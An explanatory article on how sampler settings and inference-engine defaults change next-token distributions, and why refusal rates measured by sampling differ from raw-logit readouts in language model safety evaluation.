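# Sampler settings and raw-logit readouts in language model evaluation

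## Logits, sampling and the two ways of measuring a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a score for every item in a fixed vocabulary as the possible next item. A separate and much simpler procedure, the sampler, uses the scores to choose an item and adds it to the text, and the network then computes new scores for the longer text. Researchers can therefore test a model either by reading the scores or by running a sampler and judging the text it produces. Safety researchers do both, for instance to measure how reliably a model refuses dangerous requests, and the two methods can give quite different results for the same model and request.

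### From text to logits and back to text

Before text reaches the network, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens, the common words and word fragments that make up the vocabulary. *Towards Anonymous Neural Network Inference* (2025) lists Byte-Pair Encoding and SentencePiece as typical methods, both of which work with frequent fragments. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* gives the length of a token as about four characters, so 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 words. A short common word such as "I" or "Here" is usually one token, and a rare word may take three or four.

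For each token in the vocabulary the network produces a logit, an unnormalised score that can be any positive or negative number and means little by itself. A function called softmax turns the whole list of logits into probabilities. With z₁, z₂ and so on up to z_V for the logits of a vocabulary of V tokens, the probability of token i is

p_i = exp(z_i) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_V)]

The exponentials make every entry positive, and the division makes the entries add up to 1. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 10 to every logit changes nothing. A token with a logit 2 higher than another's is about 7.4 times as probable, whatever the remaining logits are.

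Suppose a user asks a chat model how to open a neighbour's front door without the key, and the model has an unrealistically small vocabulary of four tokens. The logits for the first token of the reply are 5 for "I", 3 for "Here", 2 for "The" and 1 for "Sorry". Their exponentials are 148.4, 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7, and dividing each by the sum, 178.6, gives probabilities of 0.83, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.02. These probabilities are the raw distribution, which is the next-token distribution that softmax produces from unmodified logits.

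The simplest sampler draws a token at random from the raw distribution, so "I" comes up about 83 times in 100. Most samplers in use change the distribution before they draw. Temperature sharpens or flattens it, top-k and top-p remove the less probable tokens, and penalties lower the probability of tokens that have already appeared. A sampler with temperature 1, no cut-off and no penalties leaves the raw distribution unchanged.

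Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, with no random choice. Users usually request it by setting the temperature to 0, though Google Cloud warns that responses are then only "mostly deterministic". Greedy decoding uses only the ranking of the tokens and ignores how far apart their probabilities are. It picks "I" at 0.83, and would also pick it at 0.34 if every other token had less. Because it chooses one token at a time, it can also miss the most probable text overall. For example, if the most probable token has probability 0.6 and no continuation above 0.3, the best pair that starts with it has probability at most 0.18. Greedy decoding still picks that token, and so misses a pair with probability 0.36 that starts with a token at 0.4 and continues with one at 0.9.

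After the sampler picks a token, it is added to the context and the network computes new logits. This cycle repeats until the model produces a special end-of-sequence token or the text reaches a maximum length, as *Exploring and Mitigating Fawning Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes. Each choice therefore affects all the later ones. For example, "can't" may be very probable after "I", but if the first token is "Here", the same network may give most of its probability to "is" and then to a set of instructions. The probability of a complete response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the earlier tokens.

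### One prompt, measured twice

The question about the neighbour's door can illustrate both kinds of evaluation. In the first, the researcher runs the prompt through the network once and looks at the probabilities for the first token of the reply. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) describes a method that later work has adopted. For each model family, the researcher lists the tokens that usually open its refusals and adds up their probabilities. In the example, "I" and "Sorry" have a combined probability of 0.85. The paper then converts the sum P to log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)), which spreads out values that would otherwise crowd together near 0 or 1. Here the log-odds are about 1.7.

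A raw readout is a measurement taken from logits or log-probabilities before any sampler setting applies. The tokens that signal a refusal depend on the model. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses "I" for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, but "I" and "As" for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which also opens refusals with "As a language model". *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses a longer opening, the three tokens of "I can't", and combines the log-probabilities of two versions because the apostrophe can be either of two characters.

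The second evaluation needs a sampler. The researcher sends the same prompt 100 times, keeps the 100 full responses, and has a person or a classifier label each one as a refusal or not. If 93 are refusals, the behaviour rate is 93% for this prompt under this sampler. A behaviour rate is the share of sampled responses, under a stated sampler and set of prompts, that show the behaviour being measured. Because of sampling error, 93 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 86% to 97%. Labelling also involves choosing categories. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* distinguishes four types of refusal and five types of compliance in its reference labels, including answers that comply but add a disclaimer.

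The two invented figures, 0.85 and 93%, can both be correct because they measure different things. The readout gives the probability that the model assigns to certain first words. The count estimates how often a user would receive a refusal, provided that the evaluator ran the deployment sampler, meaning the sampler and settings used to generate text for users. A temperature below 1 could account for the whole gap in this example by making the leading "I" more probable than it was in the raw distribution.

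But the gap would remain even if the sampler drew from the raw distribution, because the first token doesn't always show whether a reply is a refusal. "I" can open a refusal or "I'd be happy to explain", and a reply that begins with "The" may turn into a refusal in its second sentence. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) allows for this ambiguity by treating an opening "I" as a possible refusal and checking later tokens. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, so their first token may belong to the working and carry little information about the answer.

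*Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024) distinguishes the probability of refusal from the probability that the response starts with a refusal token, and uses the second because the first takes so long to calculate. Calculating the first exactly would require the probability of every possible refusal. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰ different texts of 50 tokens, so researchers estimate it from a sample of responses instead. Sampling a hundred responses of up to 300 tokens can take 30,000 generation steps, plus labelling, while the first-token readout takes a single pass through the network.

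A readout can also measure small probabilities. If the raw distribution gives some alarming first token one chance in 10,000, the readout shows that probability directly, whereas 100 draws from the same distribution would most likely miss it. For judging whether the model refused, though, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* treats the full text as the more accurate evidence and the token sum as a proxy. That text is generated with greedy decoding, so the result is also a behaviour rate, but for a sampler that many users do not have.

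Tests of knowledge and skill can also use either generated text or probabilities. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) describes three versions of one benchmark. In the first, the model writes an answer as free text. In the second, the evaluator compares the probabilities of several given answers. In the third, the evaluator computes only the probability of the correct answer. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) recommends written answers for testing chatbots and probability scores for testing models that will rank or score text.

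### Model cards, system cards and recommended settings

A behaviour rate is hard to interpret without the sampler settings behind it, so evaluators need to know which settings a model is supposed to run with. For models whose weights anyone can download, they usually look in the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed these cards as records of one or two pages with nine sections, including the intended use, evaluation data, measured performance and caveats.

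Mitchell and colleagues used as examples a smile detector and a toxic-comment classifier, each of which produces a score that a threshold turns into a decision. They asked developers to state the threshold and the reason for it, and their own card for the smile detector gives all its error rates at a threshold of 0.5. Sampler settings are not among the nine sections they proposed for a card, but a sampler plays much the same role in a text generator as a threshold does in a classifier. It comes between the scores and the output, it can be changed without changing the weights, and an error rate measured at one setting may not hold at another.

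A system card has a wider subject than a model card. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) introduced a prototype for Instagram's feed ranking, arguing that a product combines several models with other technology and that a card for one model cannot show what the whole product does. Chatbot developers now use the term for their main safety report on a release. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card covers a family of models behind one product. These reports have also grown far beyond two pages. The one for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has more than 200, according to Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026).

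The boundary between the two names is loose, but OpenAI has drawn it explicitly at least once. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two models with downloadable weights, explains that OpenAI chose "model card" because other people would build the systems around these models and decide for themselves how to keep them safe. Those people also run the sampler. A company that serves a model itself can fix the sampler settings or at least supply defaults, but it can only recommend settings for a model whose weights it publishes.

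In the model card for its reasoning model R1, the Chinese developer DeepSeek recommends a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7, preferably 0.6, to prevent endless repetition and incoherent output. It gives the same advice for benchmarking, so that other people's tests show the performance it expects. For a later version, R1-0528, DeepSeek also discloses that its website and app use a temperature of 0.6, so evaluators know one of the sampler settings used in deployment. For the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro, Together AI, a company that hosts open models, passes on the developer's advice to set both temperature and top-p to 1.0, which leaves the raw distribution intact as long as no other setting alters it.

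Values on a model card take effect only if somebody types them in, so they often also appear in the generation config, generation_config.json, a file that software can read. Hugging Face, whose website hosts most open models, maintains a widely used library for running them. Until January 2023, that library kept its defaults for text generation in the file that describes the model itself. According to the announcement of the change, reproduced in overctrl's *release notes* (2023), a separate file lets developers more easily store different sets of generation settings for one model. In the example from Together AI's *Where can I locate the default parameter values for a specific model?*, the generation config for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct sets temperature to 0.6 and top-p to 0.9.

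Safety researchers also adopt these recommendations. *Mood Matters* (2026), a study of how the grammatical form of a request affects refusals, uses the settings recommended on each model family's Hugging Face page, or a default where the page recommends none. It runs Llama-3 models at temperature 0.6 and Qwen-2.5 models at 0.7, so a comparison between the two families reflects their sampler settings as well as their weights. This is sensible for learning what users of each model would see, but it is a poor way to compare the weights alone.

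A probability from the logits and a share of sampled responses are both numbers between 0 and 1, and evaluators can report either as "the model refuses 85% of the time". If the 85% is a first-token probability, nobody has tested whether users get refusals at that rate. Evaluators can make the opposite mistake just as easily. One who finds no harmful answer in 100 responses at the recommended settings may report that the model does not give such answers, when top-p has only cut off a harmful opening that has a probability of 0.01 in the raw distribution. Anyone who downloads the weights and turns top-p off will get that opening about once in 100 tries.

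## How temperature, top-k and top-p change the next-token distribution

An evaluator can calculate a sampler's effect on the next token from the raw distribution and the settings, without generating any text. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka explains that temperature changes the relative probabilities of all tokens, top-k limits the choice to a fixed number of tokens, and top-p limits it to a number that varies with the distribution.

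Suppose a researcher sends a chat model a harmful request, and the raw distribution for the first token of the response is "I" 0.90, "Sorry" 0.06, "Sure" 0.03 and "Here" 0.01. "Sorry" starts a refusal, "Sure" and "Here" start compliant answers, and "I" can start either. About 30 of every 1,000 responses sampled from the raw distribution will start with "Sure".

### Temperature

Temperature divides every logit by a number T before softmax:

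p_i(T) = exp(z_i/T) / [exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + … + exp(z_V/T)]

Since exp(z/T) is exp(z) raised to the power 1/T, the same result comes from raising each raw probability to the power 1/T and dividing by the new total. For any two tokens i and j,

p_i(T) / p_j(T) = (p_i / p_j)^(1/T)

Temperature therefore multiplies the log-odds between two tokens by 1/T, regardless of the other tokens. "I" is 30 times as probable as "Sure" in the raw distribution, which is a log-odds of 3.40. A temperature of 0.6 multiplies that by 1.67 to give 5.67, or odds of about 290 to 1. The four probabilities become about 0.985, 0.011, 0.0034 and 0.0005, so "Sure" opens about 3.4 responses in 1,000.

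The probability of the most common opening has risen only slightly, from 0.90 to 0.985, but "Sorry" has become 5.6 times rarer, "Sure" nearly 9 times and "Here" 18 times. The lower an opening's raw probability, the larger the factor by which it falls. A temperature of 0.6 would reduce an opening with a raw probability of one in 10,000 to about one in 4 million. A setting that seems to change ordinary text only slightly can therefore make a rare response too unlikely for any test that relies on sampling to find.

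Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution. At 1.5 the probabilities are about 0.76, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.04, so "Sure" opens 79 responses in 1,000. At 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software has to handle that setting separately. vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, switches to greedy decoding at any temperature below 0.00001.

At any temperature T above 0, the tokens keep their ranking and none reaches a probability of zero. Anyone who knows T and the full list of processed probabilities can recover the raw distribution by raising each probability to the power T and dividing by the new total.

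### Top-k and top-p

Top-k and top-p each choose a set S of tokens to keep, give every other token a probability of zero, and renormalise, which means dividing the surviving probabilities by their sum so that they again add up to 1:

q_i = p_i / (sum of p_j over all j in S) if i is in S, and q_i = 0 otherwise

Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p. Software can remove the other tokens by setting their logits to minus infinity, because the exponential of minus infinity is zero. Softmax then renormalises the probabilities of the remaining tokens.

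A top-k of 20 changes nothing in the example because there are only four tokens. A top-k of 3 removes "Here" and raises "Sure" from 0.030 to 0.0303. A top-p of 0.95 has a larger effect. "I" alone falls short of 0.95, and adding "Sorry" brings the total to 0.96, so only these two remain, with probabilities of 0.9375 and 0.0625. If temperature 0.6 is applied first, "I" already has 0.985, and top-p 0.95 removes every other token. Temperature 0.6 alone lowers the expected number of responses that open with "Sure" from 30 in 1,000 to 3.4, and adding top-p 0.95 lowers it to zero.

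Holtzman, Buys and colleagues introduced top-p, which they called nucleus sampling, in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019). They wanted to know why text sampled from the raw distribution was so often incoherent. They generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model with 762 million parameters, and compared them with human text. One measure was perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. Passages sampled from the raw distribution had higher perplexity than human text, and methods that search for the most probable text produced repetition. Top-p came closest to the perplexity of human text.

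Their explanation was an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens, each improbable, that together receive too much probability. If the tail has 1% of the probability at each step, a 200-token passage contains two tail tokens on average, and each affects everything after it. A tail is unavoidable because, as *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) notes, softmax gives some probability even to tokens that make no sense as a continuation.

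It is unclear how much of this applies to current chat models. GPT-2 Large was a small model that continued web pages and had no assistant training. DeepSeek recommends running V4 Pro with top-p at 1.0, which disables top-p truncation. This suggests that at least one developer no longer thinks its model needs it.

Holtzman and colleagues also explained why a fixed k works badly. Hundreds of next words are reasonable after some contexts, but only one or two after others. A small k removes good words in the first case, and a large k keeps bad ones in the second. Renormalisation then makes those bad words more probable than they were before. Top-p adapts the number of tokens it keeps to the context, and it also limits how much renormalisation can raise their probabilities. With top-p at 0.95, the tokens it keeps hold at least 0.95 of the probability, so renormalisation multiplies each token's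 probability by at most about 1.05. Top-k has no such limit. On a flat distribution over 1,000 tokens, a top-k of 20 keeps 2% of the probability, so renormalisation multiplies each remaining token's probability by 50.

Noarov, Mallick and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Top-k Decoding For Language Models*, supply a theoretical basis for top-k. They assume that only a few next tokens are truly possible and that the network's probabilities are a noisy version of that short list. The task is then to find a distribution q that stays close to the raw distribution p while paying a fixed cost λ for every token it keeps. Using the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the quantity to minimise is

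sum of q_i ln(q_i / p_i) + λ × (number of tokens kept)

For a kept set with total raw probability P, the best q is p_i / P, which is ordinary renormalisation, and the first term is then −ln P. This is smallest when P is largest, so the best set of any given size consists of the most probable tokens. In the four-token example, the first term is 0.105, 0.041, 0.010 or 0 when one, two, three or four tokens are kept. Adding the second token lowers it by 0.065 and adding the third lowers it by 0.031, so when λ is 0.05 it is best to keep two. With the same λ, it is best to keep 20 tokens from the flat distribution over 1,000.

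The derivation supports keeping the most probable tokens and dividing their probabilities by their sum, as top-k does. It does not support using the same k at every step, since the best k depends on the distribution, much as Holtzman and colleagues had argued. Dividing by the sum also depends on the choice of KL divergence. Other divergences in the same family shift extra probability to the leading tokens or spread it more evenly among the tokens kept. Noarov and colleagues found that some of these alternatives performed competitively with top-k on open-ended text and mathematical problems.

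Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) prove in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that discarding every token below a suitable probability threshold can guarantee that each remaining token has a nonzero true probability, meaning that it could occur in the language the model was built to imitate. Some of the discarded tokens may be possible continuations too. The researchers also propose a method that identifies acceptable tokens without a threshold. In their tests, it did better than threshold methods on open-ended text generated with nearly greedy settings.

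This is a significant gap for a safety evaluator because truncation, which is meant to improve the text by removing noise, can also remove responses that the model learned. "Sure" at 0.03 may be a response that the model gives 3% of the time, and top-p removes it just as it would remove a nonsensical token.

### Min-p and the repetition penalty

Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least m times that of the most probable token, then renormalises the probabilities of the tokens it keeps. With m at 0.05, the cut-off in the example is 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045, so "I" and "Sorry" stay. The cut-off falls when the most probable token has a lower probability, so more tokens can stay. *Turning Up the Heat*, which introduced the method, reports better quality and diversity than earlier samplers for Mistral and Llama 3 models, especially at high temperatures.

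The repetition penalty lowers the logit of any token that has already appeared, dividing it by a number θ if it is positive and multiplying it by θ if it is negative. Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation* cites a θ of about 1.2 as a good balance and notes that words in the prompt usually count as having appeared. If the prompt contains "Sorry" and that token's logit is 6, a θ of 1.2 lowers it to 5, and "Sorry" opens 23 responses in 1,000 instead of 60. Adding 6 to all four logits would leave the raw distribution unchanged, but with the penalty "Sorry" would open only about 9. Calculating the penalty's effect therefore requires the logits, not just the probabilities. The penalty can also change the output of greedy decoding, because it can change which token ranks first.

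According to nm-vllm's *Sampling Parameters*, the presence penalty depends only on whether a token has appeared in the generated text, and the frequency penalty only on how often, so neither can affect the first generated token. The same page lists the values that turn each setting off: 1 for temperature, top-p and the repetition penalty, 0 for min-p and the presence and frequency penalties, and −1 for top-k.

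### Why the order of the steps matters

Temperature and top-k give the same result in either order, because temperature does not change which k tokens rank highest. Order matters with top-p, because top-p depends on how much probability the leading tokens have, and a temperature below 1 gives them more. The table shows the expected number of responses, out of 1,000, that begin with each token.

| Sampler | "I" | "Sorry" | "Sure" | "Here" |
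|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw distribution | 900 | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Top-k 20 | 900 | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Temperature 0.6 | 985 | 11 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| Top-p 0.95 | 937.5 | 62.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p 0.95, then temperature 0.6 | 989 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.6, then top-p 0.95 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows use identical settings in a different order. When top-p comes first, it cuts the raw distribution, and "Sorry" remains and opens 11 responses in 1,000. When temperature comes first, top-p removes "Sorry", so it never opens a response. A temperature above 1 reverses the effect because it flattens the distribution, so top-p keeps more tokens when it comes second.

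Common software packages apply these steps in different orders. According to its documentation, vLLM applies penalties first, then temperature, then min-p, and then top-k and top-p. The Hugging Face library passes the logits through a list of processors in sequence, and its code places temperature before top-k and top-p. llama.cpp, which many people use to run open models on their own computers, applies temperature last. Debian's manual page for *llama-server* gives the default order as penalties, top-k, top-p, min-p and temperature, with several other samplers in between that are off by default.

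The manual page also lists default values of 0.8 for temperature, 40 for top-k, 0.95 for top-p and 0.05 for min-p. In llama.cpp's order, top-p and min-p both leave "I" and "Sorry" in the four-token example, and temperature then reduces the share of responses that open with "Sorry" to about 33 in 1,000. In vLLM's order, temperature first lowers the probability of "Sorry" to 0.034 times that of "I", which is below the min-p cut-off of 0.05, so every response opens with "I". Copying all four values from one program to the other therefore produces a different sampler. Copying them between two installations of llama.cpp may also do so, because an option lets the user change the order.

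The penalties also differ in scope. By default, llama.cpp checks the last 64 tokens for repetitions, whereas nm-vllm's repetition penalty, according to its description, covers the prompt and all the text generated so far. A penalty of 1.2 can therefore affect different tokens in the two programs once the conversation is longer than a few sentences.

When a program applies top-k and then top-p, the tokens that survive can depend on whether it renormalises the probabilities in between. A user of Hugging Face's forum raised this in *Order of execution of Top-K, Top-P sampling along with temperature*, using five tokens at 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.05, a top-k of 3 and a top-p of 0.51. Ignoring temperature, two tokens survive either way. With a top-p of 0.45, only the first token survives if the program renormalises, because its probability rises to 0.5. Without renormalisation it stays at 0.4,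 so a second token is kept to reach the threshold.

Evaluators need to know which probabilities the software reports, as well as the order in which it applies the sampler settings. By default, the current version of vLLM returns log-probabilities from before temperature, penalties and truncation, so its output can show "Sure" at 0.03 even when the sampler can never pick that token.

### A token with zero probability and a behaviour that still occurs

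Temperature does not change the support of the distribution, which is the set of tokens with nonzero probability, but truncation with top-k or top-p shrinks it. After top-p has removed "Sure", no number of sampled responses can show whether its raw probability was 0.03 or one in a billion. The sampler can never produce a particular 50-token text if truncation removes even one of its tokens at that token's position, however probable the other 49 are.

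The behaviour that the text represents may still occur through other wordings. Suppose that in the running example the token after "I" is either "can't", with a raw probability of 0.7, which leads to a refusal, or "'d", with 0.3, which leads to "I'd be happy to help" and a harmful answer. Sampling from the raw distribution then gives a harmful answer 31% of the time, 27% through "I" (0.90 × 0.3) and 4% through "Sure" and "Here". With temperature 0.6 followed by top-p 0.95 at both steps, every response opens with "I". At the second token, temperature lowers the probability of "'d" from 0.3 to 0.196, and top-p keeps it because "can't" has only 0.804, below the 0.95 threshold. About 19.6% of responses are still harmful, even though none begins with "Sure".

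The sampler reduced the behaviour from 31% to about 20%, mostly by sharpening the distribution over the token after "I", but an evaluator who counted openings with "Sure" would have found the behaviour gone. The outcome depends heavily on this second step. If "'d" had started with a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.3, temperature and top-p would have removed it too, and the model could not have reached a harmful answer through "I'd".

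Even banning a word leaves the model other ways to complete a sentence. In an example from Hugging Face's documentation, GPT-2 completes "In a word, the cake is a" with "bit of a mess". After the user bans "mess", it writes "bit of a surprise". The user also has to ban the right token, since a tokeniser may represent a word differently depending on whether a space comes before it. Truncation is less consistent than a ban because the sampler decides which tokens to remove separately at each position. A word that it removes as the first token may be allowed ten tokens later, or as the first token of the response to a slightly different prompt.

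### Temperature at each token and over a whole response

Samplers apply temperature to one token at a time and renormalise after each. For responses longer than one token, this generally gives different results from applying temperature to complete responses, which would give a response with raw probability P a new probability proportional to P^(1/T). When T is below 1, that would make every improbable response rarer relative to every probable one.

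Another prompt has only three possible responses, each two tokens long. The first token is "I" with probability 0.6 or "Sure" with probability 0.4. After "I" comes "can't" or "won't", each with probability 0.5, and after "Sure" there is always a comma. The raw probabilities are therefore 0.3 for "I can't", 0.3 for "I won't" and 0.4 for "Sure,". A temperature of 0.5 keeps the arithmetic simple, because raising probabilities to the power 1/T then means squaring them.

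Applying temperature 0.5 to whole responses squares their probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 to give 0.09, 0.09 and 0.16, which renormalise to 0.265, 0.265 and 0.471. Applying it token by token squares the first choice's probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to give 0.36 and 0.16, which renormalise to 0.692 and 0.308. The second choice does not change, because its two probabilities are equal, and the comma is still certain. The three responses then have probabilities of 0.346, 0.346 and 0.308.

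| Response | Raw probability | Temperature 0.5 on whole responses | Temperature 0.5 on each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't" | 0.30 | 0.265 | 0.346 |
| "I won't" | 0.30 | 0.265 | 0.346 |
| "Sure," | 0.40 | 0.471 | 0.308 |

The same temperature makes compliance more common when applied to the distribution over whole responses and less common when applied token by token. "Sure," is the most probable single response, so sharpening the distribution over responses makes it more likely. At the first token, however, "I" leads by 0.6 to 0.4, so sharpening favours "I", even though its probability later splits between two wordings. A model with many ways of refusing and one standard way of complying would show this pattern, and a model with many ways of complying and one standard refusal would show the opposite.

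In the formulas, the difference lies in the normalisers. Temperature on whole responses divides every P^(1/T) by the same number. Temperature on each token divides by a separate number at each step,

Z(context) = sum over all tokens v of p(v | context)^(1/T)

and this number depends on the tokens chosen so far. Here it is 0.52 at the first step, then 0.5 after "I" and 1 after "Sure". The two methods agree if T is 1, or if the product of these numbers happens to be the same for every response. As T approaches 0, the first method picks the most probable complete response, while the second becomes greedy decoding and can miss it.

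An evaluator who has only the total log-probability of a response cannot convert it to another temperature. For "Sure," at temperature 0.5, dividing the log-probability by 0.5 gives the logarithm of 0.16, but the sampler produces that response with probability 0.308. The conversion requires the normalizing constant Z at every step, and computing Z requires the probabilities of all the tokens the model could have chosen there.

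## Default sampler values in open-weight releases and which ones take effect

An evaluator has to know a sampler's settings to calculate what the sampler does, but often nobody involved in the evaluation chose them. A request to an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, may set only the temperature. The software then takes values for top-p, top-k and the repetition penalty from a file, a launch option or its own code.

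### From the model card to the request

An inference engine, the program that loads the weights and generates text, combines sampler settings from the developer's generation config, its own defaults and the caller's request. It doesn't automatically apply the settings recommended on the model card.

Values in the request usually override those in the generation config, which override the engine's defaults. *SamplingParamsGenerationConfigDefaults*, from the software company Modular, gives this order for Modular's engine. *SamplingParams class*, from the AI chip maker Furiosa, describes the same order for Furiosa's server, which applies it to each setting separately. If the generation config sets a temperature of 0.7 and a top-k of 50, and the request sets only a top-p of 0.9, the sampler uses all three, a combination that possibly nobody has tested.

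The server's operator can also change the defaults. vLLM loads the developer's generation config unless the operator configures it to ignore the file or load one from another folder. The --override-generation-config option merges the operator's values into the developer's file. If the operator sets the temperature to 0.5 this way, every caller who omits the temperature gets 0.5, but the caller's code doesn't show this value. SGLang, another engine, also reads the developer's file by default, but its operators can switch to a fixed set of defaults.

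Without a generation config, the default sampler settings depend on the engine. SGLang uses a temperature of 1.0 with no truncation, which samples from the raw distribution. OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.generate.generation_module.config*, part of the software behind the open OLMo models, sets the default temperature to 0.0, which means greedy decoding. llama.cpp uses 0.8 along with top-k, top-p and min-p. In the earlier example, "Sure" has a raw probability of 0.03 as the first token of a response to a harmful request. An evaluator who leaves out every setting would get about 30 responses in 1,000 starting with "Sure" from SGLang, and none from OLMo-core or llama.cpp.

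The program that sends the request can have defaults too. christopherowen reports in *Temperature setting not applied correctly when using OpenAI Compatible Provider* that the coding assistant Roo Code sent a temperature of 0.0 whenever the user left the "custom temperature" box unchecked. The user expected the server's default to apply, but a value in the request takes precedence, so the server used greedy decoding. Hosted services can also add their own values. Sutro uses a temperature of 0.75 when the caller sends no sampling parameters, but drops that default if the caller sends any.

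Length limits also have defaults, and they can affect a behaviour rate as much as temperature does. SGLang's basic generation endpoint stops after 128 tokens by default, and Furiosa's parameter class sets the default at 16, or about a dozen words. A response cut off that early may include an apology but not the instructions that follow it. In vLLM, a maximum length in the generation config is an exception to the order of precedence, because it caps every request, including those that set a higher limit. Furiosa's server treats the same entry as an ordinary default, which a request can exceed.

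### Published values for several model families

*Mood Matters* lists the settings it used for seven model families and its fallback settings. The table adds the developer's advice for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is much newer than the DeepSeek family in the paper. A dash means no value is listed.

| Family | Temperature | Top-p | Top-k | Raw probability a second token must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
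| Llama 3 | 0.6 | 0.90 | – | 0.21 |
| Olmo 3 | 0.6 | 0.90 | – | 0.21 |
| Tulu 3 | 0.6 | 0.90 | – | 0.21 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.7 | 0.80 | 20 | 0.27 |
| Apertus | 0.8 | 0.90 | – | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek (older family) | 0.7 | 0.95 | – | 0.11 |
| Gemma 3 | – | 0.95 | 64 | 0.05 |
| Fallback | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.0 | 1.0 | – | 0 |

The last column is a calculation from the other three. Suppose only two tokens are possible at some point in a response, such as "can't" and "'d" after "I", and the less probable one has raw probability q. Temperature raises the odds between them, (1 − q)/q, to the power 1/T. Top-p then removes the less probable token if the other has already reached p on its own, so the less probable token survives only if

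q > 1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^T)

For Llama 3, p/(1 − p) is 9, and 9 to the power 0.6 is 3.74, so the threshold is 1/4.74, or about 0.21. The calculation uses 1.0 for Gemma 3's missing temperature and applies temperature before top-p, as vLLM does. Top-k makes no difference because there are only two tokens.

With the Qwen 2.5 settings, a model never continues with "'d" even when that continuation has a 25% probability in the raw distribution. With the Llama 3 settings, the same is true at 20%. Users who keep these recommended settings are therefore protected from some behaviour that is quite common in the raw distribution, but the recommended settings for DeepSeek V4 Pro provide no such protection.

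Some developers may not have chosen their default values specifically for their model. Tulu 3, for example, is a further-trained version of Llama 3.1 and has the same values as Llama 3, so its developers may have kept the values that came with the original weights.

The dashes are also ambiguous. In the Llama 3 row, the dash under top-k could mean that top-k was off or that the fallback of 50 applied. The difference would matter only where it takes more than 50 tokens to reach a total probability of 0.90, which is probably rare at the start of a refusal and more common in the middle of a story. The paper lists values for seven of the eight families it tests. The eighth, Gemma 2, presumably ran on the fallback settings.

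Differences in sampler settings also make the paper's main result harder to interpret. The researchers tried each harmful request ten times and recorded whether at least one attempt succeeded. Rewording requests into the most effective grammatical form raised this success rate for every model, with the smallest increase (15 percentage points) for the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 and the largest (71 points) for the 8-billion-parameter Apertus. Tulu 3 ran at temperature 0.6 and Apertus at 0.8. The models also differ in size and training, and the sampler probably explains only a small part of such a large gap, but readers can't determine how much from the published figures.

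### vLLM and the temperature that had no effect

A change to vLLM's defaults in early 2025 showed how a value in the generation config can override the effect of one in the request. vLLM had previously ignored the generation config unless the user asked for it. According to *Basic With Model Default Sampling*, a vLLM code example from that period, this was to keep behaviour consistent with earlier versions, and the setting "auto" turned the file on. Version 0.8.0 made "auto" the default.

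SorenNumind (2025) reported on 20 March, in vLLM's GitHub issue 15241, *Temperature is ignored in vLLM 0.8.0/0.8.1*, that the temperature setting no longer had any effect. SorenNumind sent ten random letters and digits to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an Alibaba model that accepts images and text, at a temperature of 10. Version 0.7 and earlier had always returned random output up to the maximum length at that temperature. The new version replied at every temperature with a sensible sentence saying that the characters didn't seem to mean anything.

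A vLLM developer saw the same result with Qwen2.5-VL but not with Llama or the text-only Qwen2.5-7B. Another developer, ywang96, then ran Qwen2.5-VL offline, calling vLLM directly from Python instead of sending requests to a server. At temperature 0, the model completed "Hello, my name is" the same way all four times. At temperature 10, it produced fragments of code and words in several alphabets. Since temperature affected the output offline, ywang96 at first suspected the server's interface.

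The next day ywang96 found the cause. The generation config for Qwen2.5-VL set top-p to 0.001 and top-k to 1. SorenNumind's request set the temperature but not top-p or top-k, so the server took those from the config. A top-k of 1 keeps only the most probable token, and temperature doesn't change which token that is.

In the earlier four-token example, a temperature of 10 flattens the distribution to about 0.32 for "I", 0.25 for "Sorry", 0.23 for "Sure" and 0.20 for "Here", so about 229 of 1,000 responses would open with "Sure". With top-k set to 1, all 1,000 open with "I". The top-p of 0.001 would have had the same effect on its own, because "I" has a probability above 0.001 at either temperature.

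ywang96 recommended launching the server with --generation-config vllm, which makes vLLM ignore the developer's file, and SorenNumind confirmed that this worked. The developers closed the issue as a change of default behaviour rather than a bug, and promised to update the documentation. vLLM's *Quickstart* now warns users that the generation config applies by default.

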